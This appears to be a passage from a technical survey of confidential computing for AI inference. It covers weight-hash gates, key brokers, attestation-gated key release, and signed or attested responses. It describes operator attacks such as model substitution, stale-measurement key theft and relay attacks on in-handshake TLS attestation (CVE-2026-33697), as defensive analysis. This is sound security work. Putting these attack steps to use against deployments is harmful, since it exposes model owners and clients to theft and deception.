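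COCOON uses a similar design. Its build script downloads a fixed version of a model, puts the files in a reproducible archive, and computes a dm-verity hash. Several VMs on a machine can share one copy of the archive because none can write to it and each checks what it reads.

### What happens when the hash is wrong

The visible result depends on what the operator has changed.

If the operator edits only r in the configuration file, the file no longer matches its attested hash on the command line and the boot process stops. If the operator also updates that hash, the machine boots normally and serves the substitute model, because the gate checks the weights against the operator's r. The change then shows up only in the measurement, which the client's verifier must reject.

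If the operator attaches another model's weight disk, the first blocks fail the check, so the VM cannot mount the disk and the inference server has no model to load.

If a single block has been altered, the disk may still mount, because dm-verity has not yet read that block. When the server tries to read it, the kernel returns an input/output error instead of the data. A program that has mapped the file into memory receives a signal that normally terminates it.

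In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, any of these changes to the model would produce the wrong hash for the complete file, and the enclave would shut down before accepting a prompt. With dm-verity, a successful start shows only that the blocks read so far were correct. This difference is small for weights, because a server normally reads all of them before it answers a prompt, and the kernel checks any blocks the server reads later.

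The server has to stop when a read fails. If it filled the missing block with zeros and continued, it would answer with a damaged model even though the kernel had correctly refused to return the bad block. Bednar found a comparable flaw in Venice's attested gateway, which records the result of checking the next machine but does not stop when that check fails. A weight gate built the same way would log the mismatch but let the server keep answering with the wrong model.

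### Whether the server uses the weights that passed

dm-verity protects a disk but does not make the server load its model from there. In Tinfoil's example, the configuration file also contains the command that starts vLLM, and that command gives the path of the verified disk, with r as part of the name. A different command could tell the server to download another model into one of the container's writable folders. It could also load an adapter, a small set of additional weights that changes how a model behaves. The verified disk would remain intact throughout.

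The server can also change the model after reading the correct weights. Tinfoil built Modelwrap partly because providers may silently quantize a model (store its weights with fewer bits) or limit how much text it can process at once. If a provider quantizes the files before packing them, the hash r changes, but an inference server can also quantize the weights as it loads them, which leaves r the same. The client is protected against this only because the attested configuration also includes the start-up command, where a reader can look for such options.

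The command in Tinfoil's example sets the model name that the server reports to its users. This name is free text, so an operator could serve a small model under the name of a large one. Anyone who reads the configuration could see that the name doesn't match r, but a client who looked only at the name in the response could not.

After the weights are in memory, dm-verity has no further role. The client then depends on the hardware to keep the host from altering the weights and on the software inside the VM not to overwrite them. Neither r nor the measurement would reveal such a change.

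### Checking the model while it runs

*AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that keeps checking the model while it runs. It is meant for companies that sell phones and similar devices with a built-in model and want the hardware to run only models they have approved. These devices usually have between 10 and 32 MB of protected memory, far too little for a language model, so the model runs in unprotected memory, where someone could replace it.

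Before the device ships, the manufacturer adjusts the weights slightly so that every layer of the model carries a watermark. When given secret inputs, each layer produces outputs that the manufacturer can decode into a signature. By default, the device checks the watermark after every 100 tokens (word fragments) the model generates. It copies a few randomly chosen layers into a protected environment, runs the secret inputs through them, and blocks the model if any part of the signature is wrong.

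Sampling can miss a change. If the model has L layers, an attacker has altered t of them, and each check samples k, the chance of escaping n checks is:

P = [C(L − t, k) / C(L, k)]ⁿ

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For a model with 36 layers, four of them altered and four sampled in each check, Zhang and colleagues calculate a 61% chance of escaping one check and a 0.7% chance of escaping ten. By the same formula, an attacker who alters only one layer has a 32/36 chance of escaping one check and about a 31% chance of escaping ten.

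The checks increased the time per token by 9.3% for models stored at 4 bits per weight and 8.3% at 8 bits. Zhang and colleagues compared the checks with running the entire model piece by piece in the protected environment, which added 473% and 626%, respectively.

AttestLLM could not simply replace the weight gate on a rented server. Zhang and colleagues assume that the operating system is trustworthy and correctly reports changes to the memory that holds the model, but on a rented server the client wants protection from the operator, who controls the host's operating system. They tested only on an Arm processor of the kind found in mobile devices. A watermark is also a looser test than a hash. It should catch a replaced or retrained layer, as it did in their experiments, but a very small change might leave the signature readable, whereas changing a single bit changes the hash.

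A confidential VM with a protected GPU can hold the whole model in protected memory, so it avoids the problem that led Zhang and colleagues to use sampling. It can check every byte once, as the model loads. But it does not check again, so it would not detect a change if someone later managed to write to that memory.

### What the hash of a secret model shows

For a public model, a client can check that r is the right hash by running Modelwrap on the published version and comparing the resulting hash with r. This requires downloading the entire model, so most clients will probably rely on someone else's check, which anyone can repeat.

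Nobody outside the company can do this for a proprietary model. Modelwrap can package a private directory of weights, and r then appears in the attested configuration as usual. Tinfoil claims only that users can verify they are getting the same model every time. This is still useful to a company that has built a product on the model, because it would know that the provider had not quietly swapped in a cheaper version. But users cannot tell from r who trained the model, how large it is, or whether it is the one the provider advertises.

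To learn more, the client needs a statement from someone who has had access to the weights. Schnabl and colleagues, for example, link the hash to the results of a safety audit, so the client knows that the model answering is the one that got those results.

Equal hashes show that the bytes are the same, but hashes can differ even when the models have no meaningful difference. Modelwrap derives the salt from the model's name and version, so packing identical weights under another name produces a different hash r. A provider could therefore rename a public model, present it as its own, and publish a hash that matches no known model.

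A hash does not keep the weights secret. In NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, the weights stay encrypted outside the confidential VM. Modelwrap also has an encrypted format to keep weights secret.

### The gate works in one direction

The weight gate makes the server in this image run only this model, but it does not stop other servers from running the same weights. The check is part of the server program, so anyone with an unencrypted copy of the weights can load them on another machine with a compatible server that omits the check.

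An operator who receives the weights unencrypted can copy them before the confidential VM starts. This does not matter for an openly published model, because everyone is allowed to have a copy. The client's concern is substitution, which the gate addresses. The gate does much less for the owner of a proprietary model. It protects the owner's reputation by stopping an operator from serving a different model under the owner's name to clients who verify the measurement, but it does not prevent the copying. Pattern Labs and Anthropic make the related point that confidential inference in general protects a model only while it is being served, and does nothing about an insecure backup of the weights somewhere else.

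To make the weights usable only inside the approved image, the owner has to encrypt them and control who gets the key.

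## How weights are withheld until the image has proved itself

A company that wants another firm to run its secret model can encrypt the weights and hand over only the ciphertext. The firm can store and copy the files but cannot use them without the decryption key. The company puts that key on a key broker, a server that releases it only to a machine whose attestation report contains an approved measurement.

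The image's measured configuration contains the hash of the weights, and the broker's policy contains the measurement of the image. The owner must therefore hash the weights first, then put the hash in the configuration, compute the resulting measurement, and add it to the policy. The owner doesn't put the key in the image or the configuration, because the operator can read both.

The hash check is still needed alongside key release. If the server fails to verify which broker it has reached, the operator can redirect it to their own broker, which supplies a key that decrypts a different model without any error. Only the hash check then stops the server from loading that model.

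NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle* allows the encrypted weights to be delivered inside the container image, on attached storage, or by download after the machine has booted. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes joint work with Tinfoil on encrypted container images that contain the weights. The digest of such an image covers the encrypted model too, but the image is again as large as the model.

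### From the signed image to the first request

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* belongs to a reference architecture for Kubernetes clusters that the company last updated in June 2026. Slightly condensed, it runs as follows:

1. The model's owner builds and signs the container image.
2. The owner encrypts the weights and writes the key-release policy.
3. The supplier of the confidential-computing software and the machine operator register the values that a correct machine should report.
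4. The operator prepares the cluster, the firmware and the protected GPUs.
5. Kubernetes picks a suitable machine, and Kata starts the container there in a measured confidential VM.
6. Software in the VM asks the broker for the model key.
7. It gets a fresh nonce and collects evidence about the processor, the GPU, the guest system, the container and the runtime policy.
8. The broker has this evidence checked against the registered values and the policy.
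9. The broker sends the key into the VM over a secure channel.
10. The inference server reads the weights in protected memory and starts accepting requests.

The verifier rejects old evidence, unexpected firmware or measurements, disabled security features, revoked certificates and GPUs in an unapproved state. After a rejection, the operator's VM still runs, but the weights on its disk stay encrypted.

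The flow gives the operator part of the job of registering the expected values (step 3). An operator who could register values freely could add the measurement of an image that copies the weights to disk, and the broker would release the key to that image. Under NVIDIA's threat model, the model's owner defines the approved measurements, and a separate key-release authority is responsible for the registered values. A deployment that follows the flow without dividing these duties would let the operator approve its own software.

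The flow also makes the broker a point of failure. A new server cannot start without the key, so NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* lists a broker outage among the events an operator's runbook should cover.

### The components of Trustee

In Confidential Containers, Trustee does the checking and holds the keys, while two smaller programs inside the VM make the requests. Red Hat describes five components:

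| Component | Where it runs | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation Agent | Inside the confidential VM | Sends the hardware's evidence to Trustee |
| Confidential Data Hub | Inside the confidential VM | Fetches keys and passes them to the container; can also mount encrypted storage |
| Key Broker Service | Outside, on a trusted machine | Manages the secrets and delivers them |
| Attestation Service | Outside, on a trusted machine | Checks the evidence |
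| Reference Value Provider Service | Within the Attestation Service | Verifies and stores the expected measurements |

The Key Broker Service forwards the evidence to the Attestation Service for evaluation and acts on the result. In the Attestation Service, a driver for the make of processor checks the signature, and then a policy engine compares the contents of the evidence with the expected measurements.

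Red Hat also describes a "passport" arrangement with two brokers, which it recommends when different organizations handle the checking and the keys. One broker checks the VM and issues it a signed token. The VM presents the token to the other broker, which holds the keys. A weight owner could keep the keys and leave the checking to a specialist, but would have to trust that specialist completely, because anyone who can issue a valid token can obtain the keys.

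A policy can also fail because the report covers too much. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes c8s, a version of Kubernetes that puts a whole cluster machine inside one confidential VM. The many pods (groups of containers) on that machine all have the same launch measurement. If the broker checked only that measurement, any pod could fetch another pod's secrets. A customer could start its own program next to the licensed inference server and fetch the model key.

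Confidential AI therefore needed to give each workload an identity that it could bind to the attestation report. It could not take that identity from Kubernetes' control software, which c8s treats as hostile. The start-up order was also a problem because the containers that fetch secrets start before the program whose identity the broker has to check. In the resulting design, a pod with a different image, or with the right image but different start-up arguments, gets the encrypted weights but not the key to decrypt them. Identifying each workload is less of a problem in NVIDIA's flow because Kata gives each pod its own VM.

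### Why a copied report does not yield the key

The broker has to deliver the key across a network that the operator may control. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an exchange in which intercepting the delivery gains the operator nothing. Write K for the key that decrypts the weights. With a nonce added, the exchange works like this:

1. Software in the protected environment generates a temporary key pair. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key p, but only the holder of the private key s can decrypt it. The software keeps s in protected memory.
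2. It asks the hardware for an attestation report that covers both the nonce and p.
3. The broker checks the signature, the nonce and the measurement m.
4. The broker encrypts K with p and sends the result.
5. The software recovers K with s and uses it to decrypt the weights.

The space for custom data in a report is small, so the software can put a hash there and send p separately. In symbols:

report = Sign(m, H(nonce, p))

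reply = Encrypt(p, K)

Someone who copies the report learns m, the nonce and the public key p, none of which is secret. If they send the report to the broker later, the nonce will have expired. If they send it in time, the broker encrypts K with p, so they can't read the reply without the private key s. If they substitute their own public key, the hash no longer matches the one the hardware signed.

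A nonce without p would not stop the operator from obtaining K. The operator could start a genuine server, open a separate connection to the broker, and pass the broker's nonce to the server, which would return a fresh and valid report. The operator could then present that report as its own and receive K. Encrypting the connection to the broker would not protect K, because the operator could decrypt it.

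The protection depends on s staying inside the environment, so the broker must refuse environments in debug mode, where the operator could read s from memory. It also depends on the hardware's signing key staying secret, because a thief who had that key could forge a report containing their own p.

In practice, deployments usually use two layers of keys, an arrangement called envelope encryption. K encrypts the weights, and a second key, which stays in a key management system (KMS), encrypts K. The server sends the encrypted K along with its report, and the KMS decrypts K and encrypts it again with p. This lets the KMS apply its policy to each request and log the request without handling the weights.

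### Where the key service can sit

Whoever controls the key service may be able to use the key without any attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three locations.

The most convenient place to keep the decryption key is the cloud provider's own key management system, under the weight owner's account. Some providers already support rules that release a key only to an attested environment. But the provider then runs both the inference machines and the key service, and could bypass those rules. A thief who takes over the owner's account can bypass them too. In an example from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, an intruder with an administrator's AWS account finds the encrypted weights in storage and the key that protects them, edits the policy to grant themselves access, and decrypts the model without needing to touch a confidential VM.

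The owner can instead run the key service on its own machine, out of the provider's reach. The owner then has to secure the network connection, protect the stored keys, and write or adopt software that validates attestation reports correctly. A mistake in that validation could let a malicious image pass. Running the service there prevents the cloud provider from editing the policy, but an intruder on the owner's network or a dishonest employee could still change it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic state that this location eliminates the risk of an attacker editing the policy, which therefore seems too strong.

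The last option is to run the key service inside the protected environment that serves the model. The environment generates the key, which never leaves it, so no outside administrator can release it. However, some confidential VMs have neither permanent storage nor a secret they can reproduce after a restart. They can keep the key in encrypted memory while they stay on, but if they lose power, the key is lost and every file encrypted only with that key becomes unreadable. An owner who wants to add servers during a surge in demand also needs a secure way to pass the key from one environment to another.

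Generating the key inside also doesn't address how the weights got there. If the owner trained the model on ordinary machines, an unencrypted copy exists elsewhere and may be easier to steal. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying that copy after encryption or training the model inside a trusted execution environment.

Real designs don't always fit one of these categories. Confidential AI runs its key broker in a separate confidential VM, which should keep the machine's administrators from reading the keys, provided the weight owner checks the broker's attestation report before giving it any. For single virtual machines, NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* has the owner load the keys and the policy into a key management system on the customer's premises, which suits a hospital or ministry whose machines cannot contact the outside world. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that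 the assurance fails whenever someone other than the owner holds the key service and only software rules protect it. An owner who uses the on-premises arrangement would therefore want tamper-resistant hardware that keeps the key from the hardware's administrators.

### RAND's recommendation for the most dangerous models

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five security levels. The top two, SL4 and SL5, are for models with dangerous capabilities, and they have to withstand thieves ranging from state-sponsored groups to the most capable nation-states. According to the summary by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing at both levels where it is available. Besides audited and signed code, it asks for two things that bear on the key:

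- The trusted execution environment must include protections against physical attacks.
- The key that encrypts the weights must be generated and stored inside that environment.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that the key requirement effectively leaves the protected environment as the only possible location. At SL5, RAND also recommends a team of experts to look for unknown flaws in the components that secure the weights.

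NVIDIA's 2026 architecture does not meet this standard as written, because its threat model excludes physical attacks and its broker sends the key in from outside. The architecture may well be adequate for a commercial model whose theft would cost money but endanger nobody. Confidential AI's separate broker comes closer because it keeps its keys inside a trusted execution environment, though not the one that uses the weights.

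Lawmakers have since begun to require protection for weights in more general terms. Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* describes an Illinois law that was signed on July 6, 2026 and takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires large frontier developers to adopt safeguards that protect their weights from theft, tampering and unauthorized access. Nee does not describe any rule about where developers must keep their keys, so RAND's recommendation remains the more specific guide.

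### How a policy can give the key away

An owner can lose the weights even if every chip works as designed. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that anyone allowed to edit the release policy can, in effect, decrypt the model. They could write a small program that saves the weights to disk, add its measurement to the approved list, and run it on genuine hardware. The attestation report would be accurate, and the broker would follow its policy correctly. An outsider could get the same power through a stolen access token, a compromised workstation or a recruited employee. NVIDIA's threat model explicitly excludes a compromised key-release administrator.

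Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key service. A log helps the owner trace a theft, though perhaps only afterward. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the key service offline and connecting it only when an approved server needs to decrypt the weights, which gives an intruder less time to act. This approach suits a few servers that run for months better than a deployment that starts new ones every hour.

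Outdated approvals can also expose the weights. Suppose an owner approves an image with measurement m₁, which later turns out to have a bug that lets the operator read its memory. The owner publishes a corrected image and adds its measurement, m₂, to the policy but forgets to remove m₁. The operator can then start the old image on sound hardware, obtain the key with a genuine report, and use the bug to extract the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this attack "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave".

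Routine maintenance makes it easy to leave an outdated measurement on the accepted list. When a measured component changes, NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* calls for new measurements and an approved policy change. It also calls for preserving rollback values, presumably so that the operator can return to the previous version if the update fails. Keeping the old value on file is harmless, but if it stays on the accepted list after a security fix, anyone who still has the old image can use it to get the key. An owner therefore has to choose between keeping rollback easy and blocking the vulnerable image, and after a serious flaw should probably give up the easy rollback.

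The ciphertext also needs protection, because a thief can store it until someone breaks into the key service or finds a weakness in the encryption, a strategy known as "harvest now, decrypt later". The operator already has the encrypted files and can also record the broker's reply, Encrypt(p, K). If the key pair uses a traditional method such as RSA, a large quantum computer could derive s from p, and s could then be used to decrypt K, and K to decrypt the weights. Owners can reduce this risk by using one of the newer encryption methods designed to resist quantum computers. The risk matters more the longer the model will stay valuable or dangerous.

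The size of the weights causes a further problem. Every cipher has a limit on how much data one key can safely encrypt, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that weights may reach it sooner than ordinary files do. AES-GCM, a common choice, can encrypt at most about 68.7 billion bytes in a single message, so the two terabytes of a trillion-weight model need at least 30 messages. Each message needs a number that has not been used before with the same key, because a thief who has two messages that share both key and number can learn how their contents differ.

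### The Weight Custody Manifest

OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, published the Weight Custody Manifest in September 2026 as an open format for release policies. The company's chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, explains the format in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*.

The manifest is a file that identifies a set of weights and contains their release policy, which lists the approved measurements of the inference server and the hardware evidence required. The builder, who owns the model, and the custodian, who runs the key broker, both sign the manifest. The broker releases the model key through an exchange that resembles the one Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe. It issues a single-use challenge, checks the evidence, and encrypts the model key with a temporary public key that the attestation report covers.

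Valid signatures alone do not make a manifest trustworthy. An operator could create two new signing keys, write a manifest that approves its own image, and sign it as both builder and custodian. The broker must therefore be configured in advance with which manifest to accept, and in OPAQUE's example it accepts only one.

Joint signatures guard against a single person editing the policy. They offer less protection against a dishonest custodian, who might be able to take the key directly from the broker without changing the manifest. Where the broker runs and who administers it therefore matter as much here as in any other design.

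Siddique ran the public example with version 0.28.2 of OPAQUE's software. The software released a placeholder key to a request with the approved measurement but not to one with a changed measurement. It also passed all 91 of its own conformance tests, which cover the manifest's signatures, key release, custody while the model runs, and models derived from other models. The reference code therefore behaved as intended on the inputs tested. The results do not show that real hardware would keep the key secret, because the processor evidence was synthetic and the tests skip the cryptographic check of the GPU.

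According to Pogorelec, OPAQUE has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers hosted by Microsoft and Google. These results are better evidence that the protocol works on actual chips, though they come from the company that designed it. An owner would still need to test the particular machine it planned to use.

### What revocation can do after release

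Until the broker releases a key, the owner can easily revoke access by removing a measurement from the policy or by turning off key release altogether, an emergency step in NVIDIA's runbook. But a server that already has the key does not need to ask for it again, so it can keep answering requests until someone shuts it down. The person able to do that may be the operator whom the owner no longer trusts.

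The Weight Custody Manifest makes authorization temporary. The server must renew it at set intervals or else stop serving and wipe its key. The operator cannot delete this rule from the server without changing the measurement, so the rule applies to any server that passed attestation.

The reference code does not settle some of the details that determine whether this works. The server needs a reliable clock, because an operator who could hold back its time could keep using an expired authorization. The server must also erase the key, K, from memory, and Agentic AI Foundation's article cautions that a change of state in a Python program does not establish that this has happened. Erasing K would still leave the decrypted weights in VM and GPU memory, so the server should clear those too.

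Revocation cannot undo a leak, because someone who has extracted K can still decrypt any ciphertext they kept, even if the broker's policy later changes. With envelope encryption, the owner can replace the outer key in moments, since only K has to be encrypted again, but this does not stop someone who already has K. Encrypting all the weights under a new key protects the new files, but K still decrypts the old copies.

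Giving each customer a different key would limit the damage somewhat. A key stolen from one customer would not open another's files, and the owner could tell from the key where the leak occurred. But every customer's files contain the same model, so a thief needs only one key and the matching encrypted files to get all the weights.

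## Whether a response can be tied to the attested image

Suppose an operator runs the approved image in one confidential VM and a cheaper model on fifty ordinary servers. When a client asks for an attestation report, the operator passes the client's nonce to the VM and returns the signed report. The operator then sends the client's prompt to an ordinary server. The report passes every check because the approved image is running in the VM, but a different model generated the answer.

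To tie a response to the attested image, the client needs a link between the attestation report and its own exchange with the server. One option is an attested channel, in which the report covers a key that secures the connection. The other is a signed response, in which the protected environment signs a statement covering the model, the prompt and the answer.

### Attested channels

Clients normally reach AI services over TLS, the protocol behind "https" addresses. A TLS 1.3 connection opens with a handshake, in which the client sends a public value gˣ and the server sends gʸ, each keeping its own exponent secret. Both sides can compute gˣʸ, but an eavesdropper who sees only gˣ and gʸ cannot. The two sides use gˣʸ to derive the keys that encrypt the rest of the connection. The server also signs the handshake with a private key that it uses for many connections. The client checks this signature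 against the matching public key, which the server usually sends in a certificate.

Tinfoil ties that longer-lived key to the hardware's report, much as a server ties its temporary key to the report it sends a key broker. The VM generates the key pair and keeps the private key in protected memory, and the hardware's report covers the public key. After verifying the report, the client opens a TLS connection and compares the server's public key with the one in the report. If the keys differ, the client sends no data.

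The fifty ordinary servers fail this comparison because none of them has the private key. The operator can forward encrypted traffic to the VM but can't read it. An old report is of little use to an impostor because the handshake shows that the server holds the private key now.

The client can then trace the answer back to the weights. TLS detects any change to the data in transit, so the answer came from software that holds the connection's keys. The attestation report shows that this software runs in a VM with measurement m, and m commits the server to weights with hash r.

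Some clients cannot compare the keys. A web page has no access to the key behind the browser's connection, and many companies send requests through their own server, which adds a password or limits usage, so the TLS connection ends there. For these clients, Tinfoil encrypts the body of each request to a second public key that the VM has attested, and also protects the body of the response. The server in between can read the headers, which it needs for routing, but not the prompt or the answer. In a browser, however, the code that checks the report usually comes from a website, and whoever controls the site could remove the check.

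### Signed responses

An attested channel can show only the client that a response came from the attested image. Both ends of a TLS connection hold the same encryption keys, so a client that shows a regulator a recorded conversation could have written the model's half of it. To convince anyone else, the client needs a signature that it could not have made itself.

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, describe a system that produces one. They designed it for parties who want a language model to work on data they won't show each other, such as two banks comparing lists of suspicious accounts. The environment issues three linked statements, each with a nonce from the verifier:

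model = Sign(H(weights), nonce)

input = Sign(H(prompt), nonce)

inference = Sign(H(system prompt, input, model, output), nonce)

The last statement contains the other two, so swapping the model or the prompt invalidates it. A verifier checks the signature and nonce as usual and recomputes the hashes. The verifier can be one of the parties or an outsider such as a regulator. Schnabl and colleagues' audit system signs responses too.

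Asking the hardware for a new report on every answer would be slow with many users. Duddu and He therefore have the hardware attest a signing key once, and software in the environment then signs each answer with that key. Anyone who later checks an answer also needs the hardware's report on the key. Alternatively, the software can put a batch of answers into a Merkle tree and have the hardware sign only the root. With four parties, each gets its own leaf and two other hashes, enough to recompute the root without seeing anyone else's data.

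The tests used three models of 7 to 9 billion weights, on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 in protected mode. Hashing the weights took about a minute at start-up. When the parties asked questions about a shared document, hardware attestation and the associated hashing added 0.07–0.13% to the running time. With the signing key, the added time fell to 0.003–0.005%.

Like the weight gate, a signed answer would not reveal a change to the weights in memory after the software hashed them. A client could ask the model the same question a hundred times and show the regulator only the worst signed answer.

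Duddu and He state that hashes of private values reveal nothing about them, which is too strong for a short or predictable prompt. Anyone who guesses the prompt can hash the guess and compare the two hashes. Adding a random salt before hashing would prevent this, but they mention salts only for the leaves of the Merkle tree.

A signature on the answer also does not keep the prompt private. The operator could read the prompt on an ordinary server, forward it to the genuine VM, and return a correctly signed answer. Xie and colleagues object to after-the-fact checks for this reason, and also because a coding agent receiving a streamed answer may run a command from the first part before the signature over the whole answer arrives. An attested channel protects each piece as it arrives. A client who wants both privacy and evidence to show others therefore needs both the channel and the signature.

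### What a router between client and model must prove

Many clients reach a model through a router, which ends the client's TLS connection and opens another to the provider. The client's attested channel then ends at the router, which holds the prompt and the answer as plain text and could alter either.

In the gateway that Xie and colleagues built, a small program on the user's machine withholds the prompt until it has verified the router's report. The report must contain the audited measurement, the user's nonce, and the hash of the certificate on the current connection.

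These checks identify the router's code. The code itself must have three further properties, which Xie and colleagues define precisely:

- **It leaks nothing of substance to the host.** What the host observes may depend on lengths, timing, token counts and similar data, but on nothing else in the conversation.
- **It relays verbatim.** The provider receives exactly the bytes the client sent, and the client receives exactly the bytes the provider returned. If the host cuts an answer short, the client can see that it is incomplete.
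- **It sends data only to fixed destinations.** The host picks a provider by name from a list inside the measured image and cannot supply an address.

Xie and colleagues prove that, if the hardware is sound and the connections are secure, a host cannot read, alter or redirect a conversation that passes through such a router. Their tests support the claim that their code has the three properties, but they leave a full machine-checked proof of the first property to future work. The router added about six milliseconds per request.

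Xie and colleagues assume that the provider is honest, and their router identifies it only by an ordinary web certificate. The client learns that the answer is what the provider sent, but not which model generated it.

Tinfoil's attested router closes that gap, because it admits a model server only after checking its measurement. The router program includes the list of which repository belongs to each model, so Tinfoil cannot reassign a model name without changing the router's measurement. Tinfoil's other systems supply only the addresses of candidate machines. For each machine it admits, the router accepts only the TLS key in that machine's report, and it repeats the check periodically.

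Each response carries a header naming the machine that served it. The header is just text, so a client can rely on it only because the client has attested the router that sent it. Clients may be unable to check the model's VM themselves, because model VMs restrict incoming connections. An auditor therefore has to read the router's code as well as the inference server's, including the code that reports usage to Tinfoil for billing. That code is supposed to send token counts and account details but no conversation text.

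### Seven ways to attest inside the handshake

Tinfoil's client fetches a report and then compares keys. Other designs build attestation into the TLS handshake, so the server delivers its report while the two sides are still agreeing on keys. The client could then reject a bad server at the same point where it rejects a bad certificate, before any program can send a prompt.

Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, argue that this approach is unsafe. They summarise an analysis with ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol. It assumes an attacker who controls the network and can copy, alter and recombine messages but cannot break the cryptography. The analysis covers seven choices of what the server puts into the report to tie it to the connection:

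| What the report covers | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce | Meta's AI service, originally |
| Client's attestation nonce | No product named |
| Early exporter | No product named |
| Server's public key | No product named |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | No product named |
| Attestation nonce and server's public key | Contrast, Cocos AI, a project of the Confidential Computing Consortium, Meta's updated specification |
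| Attestation nonce, server's public key and early exporter | An earlier proposal for an internet standard |

The TLS nonce is a random number that every client sends in its first message. The early exporter is a value that both sides compute from that same message.

Sardar and colleagues found relay attacks against all seven. In a relay attack, the client accepts a report from one machine while its connection ends at another. If the report covers only a nonce, the attacker can pass the client's nonce to a genuine machine and forward the report that comes back. The same attack works against a key broker that checks only a nonce.

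The attacker needs a position between the client and the genuine machine, and a certificate that the client will accept. An operator normally has both. The attacker doesn't need any secret from the genuine machine.

If the report also covers the server's public key, the attacker needs the matching private key. The attacker then sends the client its own gᵃ in place of the server's, signs the handshake with the private key, and presents a fresh report from the genuine machine. The report correctly describes the key's owner, but the client now shares its encryption keys with the attacker. *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026) gives two ways the attacker could get the private key. Someone outside the environment may have had it from the start, for example because they supplied it when the server started, or a bug in the server may have leaked it.

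The analysis distinguishes three levels at which a report can be tied to a connection:

- **Level 1:** the shared secret gˣʸ.
- **Level 2:** the key that encrypts the handshake, which depends on gˣʸ and both sides' first messages.
- **Level 3:** the key that encrypts application data, which depends on gˣʸ and every message up to the one that completes the server's side of the handshake.

A report tied at a higher level is also tied at the lower ones. Sardar reported in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (March 2026) that none of the mechanisms examined by then reached even level 1. None of the values in the table is a secret shared only by the client and server. The nonces and the public key are not secret, and the early exporter depends only on the client's first message.

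The client needs level 3, because the level 3 key encrypts the prompt. A report sent partway through the handshake cannot cover that key, which depends on later messages. Sardar and colleagues devised a repair within the handshake that adds a new binding value and changes the message containing the server's signature, but it reaches only level 2.

The group's earlier work dealt with diversion attacks, in which the attacker steers the client's connection to a different machine that can also pass attestation, such as one with the right software in a building where the attacker can tamper with the hardware. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that a machine also prove which organisation it belongs to, as a defence against both kinds of attack.

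### CVE-2026-33697 and the affected products

The relay attack is listed in the public catalogue of software flaws as CVE-2026-33697, with a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. According to CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-33697*, it affects versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of Cocos AI, a confidential-computing system for AI, on both AMD and Intel processors. To carry it out, an attacker has to extract the private key that the server uses during attestation.

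Sources disagree about how hard it is for an attacker to obtain the key. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697* states that the attacker needs physical access or an advanced side-channel attack. Sardar and colleagues maintain that early attestation fails in practice even without physical access. They point to leaked keys, keys supplied from outside, and keys that an attacker could guess. They cite a 2025 flaw that made some AMD processors return poorly random numbers while signalling success, though they do not claim that it exposed any particular product.

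Whether a response can be tied to the attested image probably depends on where the server's private key comes from. If software in the VM generates the key with good randomness and never leaks it, the only remaining threat is an attack on the hardware. An attacker who could read the VM's memory at will might not bother with a relay, because the prompts and weights are in that memory too. But the key is small enough to copy during a brief leak, and someone who copies it once can impersonate the server from any machine until the operator replaces it.

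The same reasoning seems to apply to Tinfoil's TLS binding, which ties the report to the server's key rather than to a particular connection. Sardar and colleagues do not list Tinfoil among the vulnerable products. An attacker would first have to extract the key from the VM.

Sardar and colleagues reported the flaw privately in October 2025. The responses since then have varied:

| Product | Response |
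|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Acknowledged the attack publicly in February 2026 and published an advisory in March |
| Confidential Computing Consortium's project | Archived its code in July 2026 |
| Contrast, from Edgeless Systems | Published an advisory in July 2026 |
| Privasys | Published advisories in September 2026, archived its early-attestation code and switched to attestation after the handshake |
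| Meta's AI service | Changed what its report covers; no acknowledgement in the published timeline |

As of September 2026, Sardar and colleagues still considered Contrast and Meta's service vulnerable.

The count of fourteen published entries against early attestation overstates the number of separate problems, since three of them describe the same flaw in Cocos AI. Another, which Edgeless Systems rated critical, concerns Contrast's policy generator and has no obvious connection to the handshake. It matters here because the generated policies failed to detect some substituted images, so the link between the image digest and the attestation report could break.

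Sardar and colleagues also compare the score of 7.5 with lower scores for hardware attacks, and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is shaky because two of the hardware attacks they list have no score.

### Attestation after the handshake

Sardar and colleagues urge developers to move attestation to after the handshake, when all the keys exist:

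1. The client and server complete an ordinary TLS handshake.
2. Each computes an exporter, a value that TLS derives from the finished connection's secrets and messages.
3. The server gets an attestation report that covers the exporter.
4. The client checks the report, compares the exporter with its own, and only then sends the prompt.

An attacker in the middle has one connection to the client and another to the genuine machine. The two connections have different secrets and therefore different exporter values. The genuine machine reports only the value for its own connection, which doesn't match the client's. A stolen certificate key doesn't help the attacker, because it reveals neither connection's secrets.

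*Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, March 2026) lists no known attacks on this method, though that does not prove there are none. The method leaves TLS unchanged, but the application has to handle the extra exchange and hold back the prompt until it finishes. The server can also repeat the exchange later, which is useful if a connection stays open for hours.

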